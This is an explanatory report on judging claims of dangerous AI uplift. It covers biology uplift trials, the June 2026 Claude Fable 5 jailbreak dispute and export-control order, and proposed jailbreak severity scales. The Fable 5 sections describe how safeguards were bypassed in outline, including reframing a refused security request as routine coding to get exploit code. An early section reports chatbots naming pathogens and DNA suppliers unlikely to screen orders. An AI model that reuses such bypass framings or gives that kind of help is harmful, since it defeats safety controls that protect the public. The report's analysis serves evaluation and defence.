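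Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores are somewhat reassuring, but no group worked without a model, so the trial could not measure uplift over a search engine. Comparing only with rivals can also hide a large cumulative increase. If each new model gives 20% more help than the one before, ten developers in a row can each report a small change while total help grows about sixfold.

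### The MIT classroom exercise

The best-known early demonstration did not compare chatbots with other sources of help. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha, Esvelt and colleagues, 2023) describes a course at MIT where students who were not scientists tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA, named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders, and pointed to detailed protocols. They also recommended that anyone without the skills hire a contract laboratory. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as someone credibly identified pandemic agents, chatbots would make those agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

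*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) objects that the exercise lacked a control group. The students might have found much of the information with a search engine in the same hour. An hour of chatting also could not show whether they could put any of it into practice.

The first controlled trials had less alarming results. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time). OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Both trials used models from 2023. The results suggest that the classroom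 exercise overstated what those models added, but the trials were too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

By 2025 the results of written planning tests looked different. That spring Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that the model's safeguards were off, that the participants were contractors, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

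The online primer *Claude 4* reports that the control group averaged 25% and the Claude group 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its limit at 2.8 times and considered the result close to it. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, which it called "a precautionary and provisional action". Both averages had a margin of 13 points. If they were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so readers can conclude very little from the gap between 2.53 and 2.8. A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. NBC News reported that neither group produced a plan that would clearly have caused mass casualties.

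Zhang and colleagues ran a broader trial, with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Almost 90% of those with models reported no difficulty with safeguards.

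For one long virology problem in this trial, the researchers gave every participant the key published paper, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Participants scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave everyone the hard part of the solution. If so, much of the models' value on such a task lies in finding public information, which counts as no help at all under the "already public" argument. This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and some models refused to help with it.

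Skilled users seem to benefit too. In an Anthropic virology trial, biologists with doctorates used either Claude Mythos Preview or the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos users made an average of 4.3 critical errors and the Opus users 6.6, according to notes on the model's system card headed *Section 2*. Even the Mythos users' plans would still need a lot of repair.

### Why a test score is not uplift

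Claims about dangerous models often cite the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to pick every true one and no false ones. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI or colleagues. They averaged about 22%.

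The test measures a model working alone on a question an expert has already written. A novice may not know what to ask, may not recognise a wrong answer, and then has to do the work. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using them. The gap is even clearer with Beam, which scored 52% on the test's text-only questions, more than double the experts' 21%, but nine of the ten novices who planned with it scored zero.

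A low score on the test was once useful evidence that a model could not give much expert help. Models now routinely outscore the experts, so the test no longer provides that evidence, and a triager cannot determine from a high score how much help a particular user got.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial of physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 people chosen at random could use the web and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the web with all known AI tools blocked, and could read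 online forums but not post questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The model group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but this difference was also not quite statistically significant. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

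This trial does not prove that chatbots give no uplift in the laboratory. Its designers had expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another reason for caution. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people with models had requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), and poor manual technique may explain less of the failure than the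 lower figure suggested.

Models had often given the wrong advice at this stage, which required analysing sequences on a computer but no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. They could not tell how many of the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

### From a trial to a single claim

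A trial can't settle most claims in time to be useful. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Even then, anyone assessing a claim about last week's model would have to rely on a trial of an older one.

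Trials also measure averages, while a triager may be worried about an exceptional user. Suppose one novice in 50 can get a lot of help from a model. A group of ten would include no such person 82% of the time, and even a group of 77 would include none 21% of the time. When one does appear, like the Kimi user who scored 56, it is hard to tell whether the result is a warning or a fluke. Trials with experts are harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

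What trials can provide is a starting estimate for the uplift assertion, which a triager can then adjust for the details of the claim.

| User and task | Evidence | Starting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, problems on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17% (Zhang and colleagues) | Uplift is likely |
| Novice, written plan | Scores rose from 25% to 63% with Claude Opus 4 | A better plan, but probably not a workable one |
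| Novice, laboratory work | About 1.4 times the success rate, very uncertain (Hong and colleagues) | Modest uplift in 2025, perhaps more now |
| Skilled biologist, written plan | Fewer critical errors with a stronger model | Uplift is likely |
| Skilled biologist, laboratory work | Little or no controlled evidence | Unknown |

These trials all concern biology, so they are a poor guide to the invented nerve-agent post. If the post had been about a virus and the user had wanted help with a written plan, a triager might reasonably raise the chance of uplift from 30% to 60%. The chance that all five assertions are true would then rise from about 9% to 18%.

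The harm grows more slowly than the uplift. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The increase in risk is presumably smaller than the uplift because an attacker also needs materials, money, secrecy and a motive.

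## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and severity scales

In June 2026 a dispute over uplift took one of the world's most capable AI models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Within days, a pseudonymous tester and Amazon separately said they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The tester posted screenshots, and Amazon's report reached the US government.

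### Pliny the Liberator's screenshots

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous person known for jailbreaking AI models, announced on X soon after the launch that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method that used several AI agents, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what they said was the system prompt, the instructions Anthropic gives the model. That part of the claim has little to do with safety, since Anthropic already publishes its system prompts.

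Anthropic did not deny that Pliny had coaxed a model into answering after it had refused, and called this a well-known limitation of nearly all language models. But it said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had not defeated the classifiers, its strongest protections.

Only Anthropic, with its logs, could check which model wrote each answer. Anthropic's statement is plausible, because Fable 5 routes sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and a cropped screenshot might not show the switch. An outside chemist could have checked whether the information was public, but SecurityWeek does not mention anyone doing so. Anthropic added that, in a wider review of recent use, it had found no sign of anyone getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. If that review relied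 on the same classifiers, it is weaker evidence, since they could miss the same request twice.

The disagreement is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic said a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition combines the third assertion (a safeguard failed) with the fifth (the answer gave uplift), so a prompt that overcomes a model's refusals but produces nothing new does not count. Such a prompt could still count as a flaw under FLARE-AI's broader definition if the answers broke Anthropic's policy. Pliny probably got past some of the model's trained refusals, but the screenshots do not establish that Fable 5 gave anyone dangerous help.

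### Amazon's report and the export-control order

Amazon made its claim in private. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss what the company had said.

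White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to people quoted in the WIRED article *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad.

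Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a script to detect the cutoff, which it recorded at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

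That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. But Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the report showed Fable 5 finding a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing new models.

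David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied for the administration in a post on Saturday, covered by Tom's Hardware. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". CNAS quotes the administration as calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner". In the Admiralty Code, that description corresponds to a letter, which grades the source's reliability, but not to a number, which grades the information's credibility. Amazon's security researchers may well deserve an A or a B, but their reliability does not settle whether the bypass they found was dangerous.

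The argument also became personal. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. These accounts don't show how dangerous the technique was, but Anthropic's willingness to act matters in judging whether officials had a milder option. A worldwide shutdown is hard to justify if the company would have put a crude filter on the technique that afternoon, but the government had fewer options if Anthropic refused, as Sacks says it did.

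### What the report contained

The fullest public description is in Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and she co-authored the international standards on the subject. Anthropic gave her the report privately. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

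By Moussouris's account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped when the researchers asked for more ordinary programming work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to do this work, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

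Her reading deserves considerable weight on what the document said and whether the work was routine. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the copy she read, and she could not assess anything the NSA or the other five companies had found separately.

Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* gives a more worrying description from people familiar with Amazon's concerns. They said the jailbreak let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which are pieces of code that demonstrate how someone could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) confirms that the model did this in one case. The "test scripts" and the "proof of concept" may be the same code, since a common way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

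The label matters when deciding whether a safeguard failed. Anthropic's classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic said the Amazon technique got only requests of that kind through. This fits the search for known flaws but fits the exploit code less well, because a list that Anthropic published two days later includes exploit development among the activities that Fable 5 should block. Anthropic's officials had told the government that the report did not demonstrate a flaw in the model's safety systems, but it is more accurate to say that a safeguard failed, possibly in a minor way.

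### Who checked what

Several parties tested the claim or reviewed the evidence, but the public cannot examine most of their work.

| Check | Who did it | Reported result | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the jailbreak | NSA | Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away | People speaking to WIRED |
| Reading of the Amazon report | Moussouris | Routine defensive work | Moussouris |
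| Same tasks given to weaker models | Anthropic | They matched Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Test of the old and new safeguards | CAISI, a US government testing centre | "Extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |
| Test of a new classifier on the technique | Anthropic does not specify | Blocks it in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |

Anthropic's comparison was the most direct test of uplift. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities described in the report. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Outsiders with access to these models and the report could repeat the comparison, so publishing a false result would have been risky.

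Some support came from outside the company. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. He also organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, which said that other models could reproduce the issues, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their signatures do not count as further checks of it.

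The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a test that every model passes cannot measure the best model's lead. Officials were worried about that lead. According to Fortune (2026), they were not persuaded by the argument about other models and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

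*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, proposed an experiment that could have settled this. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If the Fable 5 user alone succeeded, the government was right to worry. Anthropic's post says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but all the tests it describes use the tasks in Amazon's report.

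CAISI's opinion would be strong evidence if the centre had published it along with its methods. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had little reason to flatter Anthropic. But "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on June 30. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said only that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

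Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* already overstates the verdict by saying that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's post does not say this.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The new classifier targets the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic does not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on or how the classifier performs on variations of the technique. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails".

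### How the two claims became one

Much of the coverage made it hard to tell which claim had led to the order. CyberScoop wrote that the administration was reportedly alarmed by reports from "Amazon and another cybersecurity researcher". Neither Axios' account of the two days before the shutdown nor Anthropic's timeline mentions Pliny. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) stated as fact that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions but did not say who, and a reader's comment credited Pliny. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had reportedly jailbroken the model. Axios had reported that the other companies called officials, but not that each had its own jailbreak.

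Pliny's and Amazon's claims involved different methods and mostly different subjects, and Anthropic answered them differently. A reader who merges them may wrongly take each as confirmation of the other. Anthropic's statement that some of Pliny's answers came from another model doesn't weaken Amazon's report, because nobody disputes that Fable 5 produced the results in that report. Amazon's finding about software also doesn't make Pliny's chemistry answers any more dangerous.

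### Anthropic's severity scale

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined a scale on June 30 and published a draft of it on July 2. It was developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. CJS resembles the system the software industry uses to score flaws in programs. It applies only to cybersecurity, so it could not be used to rate Pliny's chemistry answers or the invented nerve-agent post.

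An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The point ranges below come from 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet.

| Axis | Points | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0–4 | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | 0–2 | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and kinds of attack |
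| Ease of weaponisation | 0–2 | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0–2 | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a technique can be easy for anyone to run and still produce output that only a security expert could use. If the output mixes a few good results with many bad ones, the gain score falls because the attacker has to judge which are good.

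The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total, out of 10, into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would rank at the top of the draft scale. An attack example that anyone could find in common tutorials would rank at the bottom.

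Two rules modify the sum. Under the first, if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Without this rule, a technique that gave attackers nothing new could score 6 points for being broad, easy and public, more than the 4 points that would go to one that gave expert-level help but was narrow, laborious and secret.

However, the rule can make a total jump when the score for gain rises from 0 to 1. If an assessor gives the broad, easy, public technique 1 point for gain instead of 0, its total becomes 7. No other one-point change on the scale can affect a total as much.

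The other rule allows assessors to use judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. They might raise it because one particular output is dangerous enough to need a response, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with other known ones. The draft is unclear about whether an assessor can raise the level of a jailbreak whose scoring stopped at zero, which matters for a technique that is harmless alone but useful as one step of a larger attack.

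### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program that a huge number of other programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In the draft's example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw at different times, and 新智元 gives these levels.

| Case | Could other tools find the flaw? | Level |
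|---|---|---|
| December 2021, an ordinary user finds it by accident | No | 4 |
| December 2021, expert testers find it with elaborate prompts | No | 2 |
| Present day | Yes, every scanner detects it | 0 |

新智元 explains the middle case by saying that the experts already had the dangerous knowledge. The draft's rules suggest a different reason. No other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain should be the same for the ordinary user and the experts. The experts' technique scores lower because it is harder to use and harder for an attacker to discover. If the accidental version earned 2 points on each of those axes and the experts' version earned none, their totals would differ by 4. An assessor could then raise the rating of the experts' version, since the draft gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of a reason to do so.

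The present-day case scores zero, even though the model's answer is much the same as in 2021, because the baseline has changed. A severity level therefore needs a date, just as a rerun does. A level can also fall without anyone repairing the safeguard, because a rival releases a model that will do the same thing. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but a long run of zeros could hide a steady increase in what attackers can do. The same problem occurs when developers compare their models only with one another.

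### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline:

- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one subject, or across several subjects.
- Depth: whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task by itself.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from material anyone can already get to help with severe harm that the attacker could not have done alone.
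- Diffusion: how far the technique has spread or could spread, from one skilled team to anyone who finds the prompt online.

CNAS's universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion resembles discoverability. CNAS has no separate axis for ease of weaponisation. Anthropic's draft has no axis for depth, which is a real omission because a jailbreak that survives through hours of automated work can do much more than one that yields a single answer. CNAS reports an example from Fable 5's model card. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

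CNAS's axes apply to any subject, so an assessor could use them to describe Pliny's claim or the nerve-agent post. But CNAS gives no points, formula or rule for when to stop, so two assessors could agree on all four axes and still disagree about what to do.

Neither scale accounts for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious against a model that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot.

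Most of the CNAS proposal is a procedure in which CAISI and the NSA would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and their variants, test them on other companies' models, judge the severity and recommend a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. In June, Anthropic published its comparison with other models 18 days after the order. Under the CNAS procedure, such a comparison would come before any order.

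### Scoring Amazon's report

The table applies both scales to Amazon's report as it stood on June 12. Neither side published a full set of scores. The last column assumes officials were right that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities and the NSA was right that the guardrails would come off.

| Axis | If Anthropic is right | If the government is right |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | 0 | 4 |
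| CJS: breadth | 1, not counted | 2 |
| CJS: ease of weaponisation | 1, not counted | 1 |
| CJS: discoverability | 2, not counted | 2 |
| **CJS result** | **Level 0** | **9 points out of 10, at or near level 4** |
| CNAS: universality | One kind of request | Many requests within cybersecurity |
| CNAS: depth | A conversation with manual steps | The same, or deeper |
| CNAS: unlocks | Already available elsewhere | Severe harm otherwise out of reach |
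| CNAS: diffusion | A few teams, but easy to reproduce | The same |

The parties would probably agree on ease of weaponisation, because the prompts were simple but the later steps took work. A confidential report from a trusted company would normally score 0 for discoverability. But Anthropic and Moussouris both say the researchers made the kind of request that programmers make every day, and in that case any attacker could stumble on it. This supports a lower score for capability gain but a higher one for discoverability, which is awkward for Anthropic unless the gain is exactly 0. If an assessor gave the gain 1 point, the total would be 5.

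新智元 scored the report at level 0 and concluded that Fable 5 never needed to go offline. That follows if the score measures what Amazon demonstrated, but the demonstration alone isn't enough to score what an attacker could do with the technique.

The draft should state which of the two it means, because the choice affects careful testers most. Testers who want to demonstrate a jailbreak safely will use known flaws or flaws they planted themselves, as Amazon's researchers did. Known flaws add almost nothing to an attacker's knowledge, so on a scale based only on the output, these testers will get a 0, while a reckless tester who attacks unpatched software will get a high score for the same technique. An assessor who receives a safe demonstration should treat the gain as unknown and arrange a harder test, such as the one thezvi proposed, before recording a 0.

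Using either scale on June 12 would have reduced most of the dispute to the question of capability gain, which a test could answer. Until that test was done, officials could have asked for a temporary filter on the technique.

### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic drafted the scale that others would use to judge its own models' failures. 新智元 objects that the company both writes the rules and benefits from them, and Resilient Cyber thinks a scale run by the companies it grades will struggle to be credible. The worry is strongest for the capability gain score, because if a developer can argue it down to zero, the other scores no longer count. The developer also usually chooses which rival models to compare and which tasks to give them. The rule against lowering a level does not help, because it applies only after someone has chosen the scores.

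Developers have to take part because they hold the logs and often the old version of the model. Anthropic, for example, was able to run its comparisons on Fable 5 when nobody outside the company could use it. Amazon's involvement in the draft also offers some protection, since Amazon has already reported one of Anthropic's models, though it has its own commercial interests.

Having the government assign the scores, as CNAS suggests, would not make them neutral. In June the administration acted on the NSA's opinion, so an NSA score would have been the agency's judgment of its own advice. The export-control order also shut out the UK AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies that had already tested Fable 5's safeguards in depth.

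Splitting the work would be better. The developer could propose a score and hand over the prompts, the outputs and the full results of its comparisons. An evaluator with no part in the decision could then repeat the capability test on tasks it chose itself and publish the score with a date.

OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used standards for software security, is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. In results published on July 29, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300.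 FAR.AI probably tested Fable 5 with its new classifier, so the results do not establish how strong its safeguards were on June 12.

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described its own severity scale as "an early draft" on its website, and neither Anthropic nor its partners appear to have published a revision or a score for a real jailbreak.

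## Effects of publicising a claim

A jailbreak scores higher on Anthropic's draft severity scale once it is public. Someone who publicises a claim can therefore make the problem worse, even if the claim is true and they only want the problem fixed.

A story about a chatbot's dangerous help can spread three things:

- the dangerous content, such as a recipe
- the way past the safeguard, such as the wording of a jailbreak
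- the news that a particular model will help

A journalist can leave out the first two and still have a story, but the third is harder to leave out because it is usually the headline.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." One kind, a data hazard, comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards potent ideas or data, even if they are already public.

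A recipe is a data hazard, but a chatbot's original plan for an attack can be an idea hazard even if a newspaper summarises it in one sentence. The exact wording of a jailbreak is also a data hazard, and a skilled tester may be able to reconstruct it from a loose description. News that a model will help is mainly an attention hazard, because it shortens the search for someone choosing among many possible methods and tools for an attack.

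The fact that information was already public may count against the claim that an AI model provided uplift, but it is a poor reason for a newspaper to print the information. Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that discussing a public idea can do no further harm.

His definition excludes false information, which can do harm in other ways. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), recalls that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because defectors made false claims about weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. A false claim can also contain accurate, dangerous information. If the invented nerve-agent post included a working recipe, the recipe would be just as dangerous as if the conversation had really happened.

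### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

The best-documented attention hazard in this field predates chatbots. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes an April 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior al-Qaeda figure, wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo.

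Al-Qaeda started its programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist could not obtain a dangerous strain, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led intervention in Afghanistan in October 2001. Public warnings may have led al-Qaeda to pursue the programme, but they made the work sound much easier than it was and did not give the group the ability to do it.

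A story about a helpful chatbot could do more damage than Cohen's bag of sugar, because readers also learn where to get help. Bergen cites research finding that terrorists typically favour accessible and reliable technologies. A story that a free chatbot answers nearly every dangerous request makes the chatbot seem to be both. Still, al-Zawahiri's message is only one case, and nobody knows how many other groups heard the same warnings and did nothing.

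### Attacks on software flaws after disclosure

Software security has better data. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched old download records to find when those files first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

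After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. Part of the increase may come from a change in what Bilge and Dumitras could measure, since they counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Companies also often release a patch at about the same time, which attackers can study to learn how the flaw works. The sample was also incomplete, since the method missed 24 flaws that Symantec's analysts had identified as exploited before disclosure.

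Attackers have since become faster. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that investigators at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, which means that attackers, on average, used a flaw about a week before its patch came out. The figure was 63 days in 2018, according to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026).

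The security company Rapid7 instead measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on a US government list of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Both measures cover only flaws that attackers used, so neither shows how often publicity leads to an attack. But they suggest that secrecy protects people less than it once did and a developer has very little time to respond once a flaw is public.

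These findings apply most directly to the second item, the way past the safeguard. A published jailbreak may spread faster than a software flaw, because anyone can copy a prompt, while exploiting a flaw often takes programming skill. But a developer can fix a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install an update. The size of the increase does not carry over to jailbreaks, because criminals attack computers in bulk for money, and far fewer people want to build a weapon.

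### Suicides after news reports

Research on suicide reporting is more relevant to the first and third items, because it concerns what people do after reading about a method. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media coverage. Most of these studies tracked suicides for about a month or less.

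| Type of coverage | Outcome | Change | 95% range | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method | Suicides by that method | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| Suicide in general | All suicides, for each extra article | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

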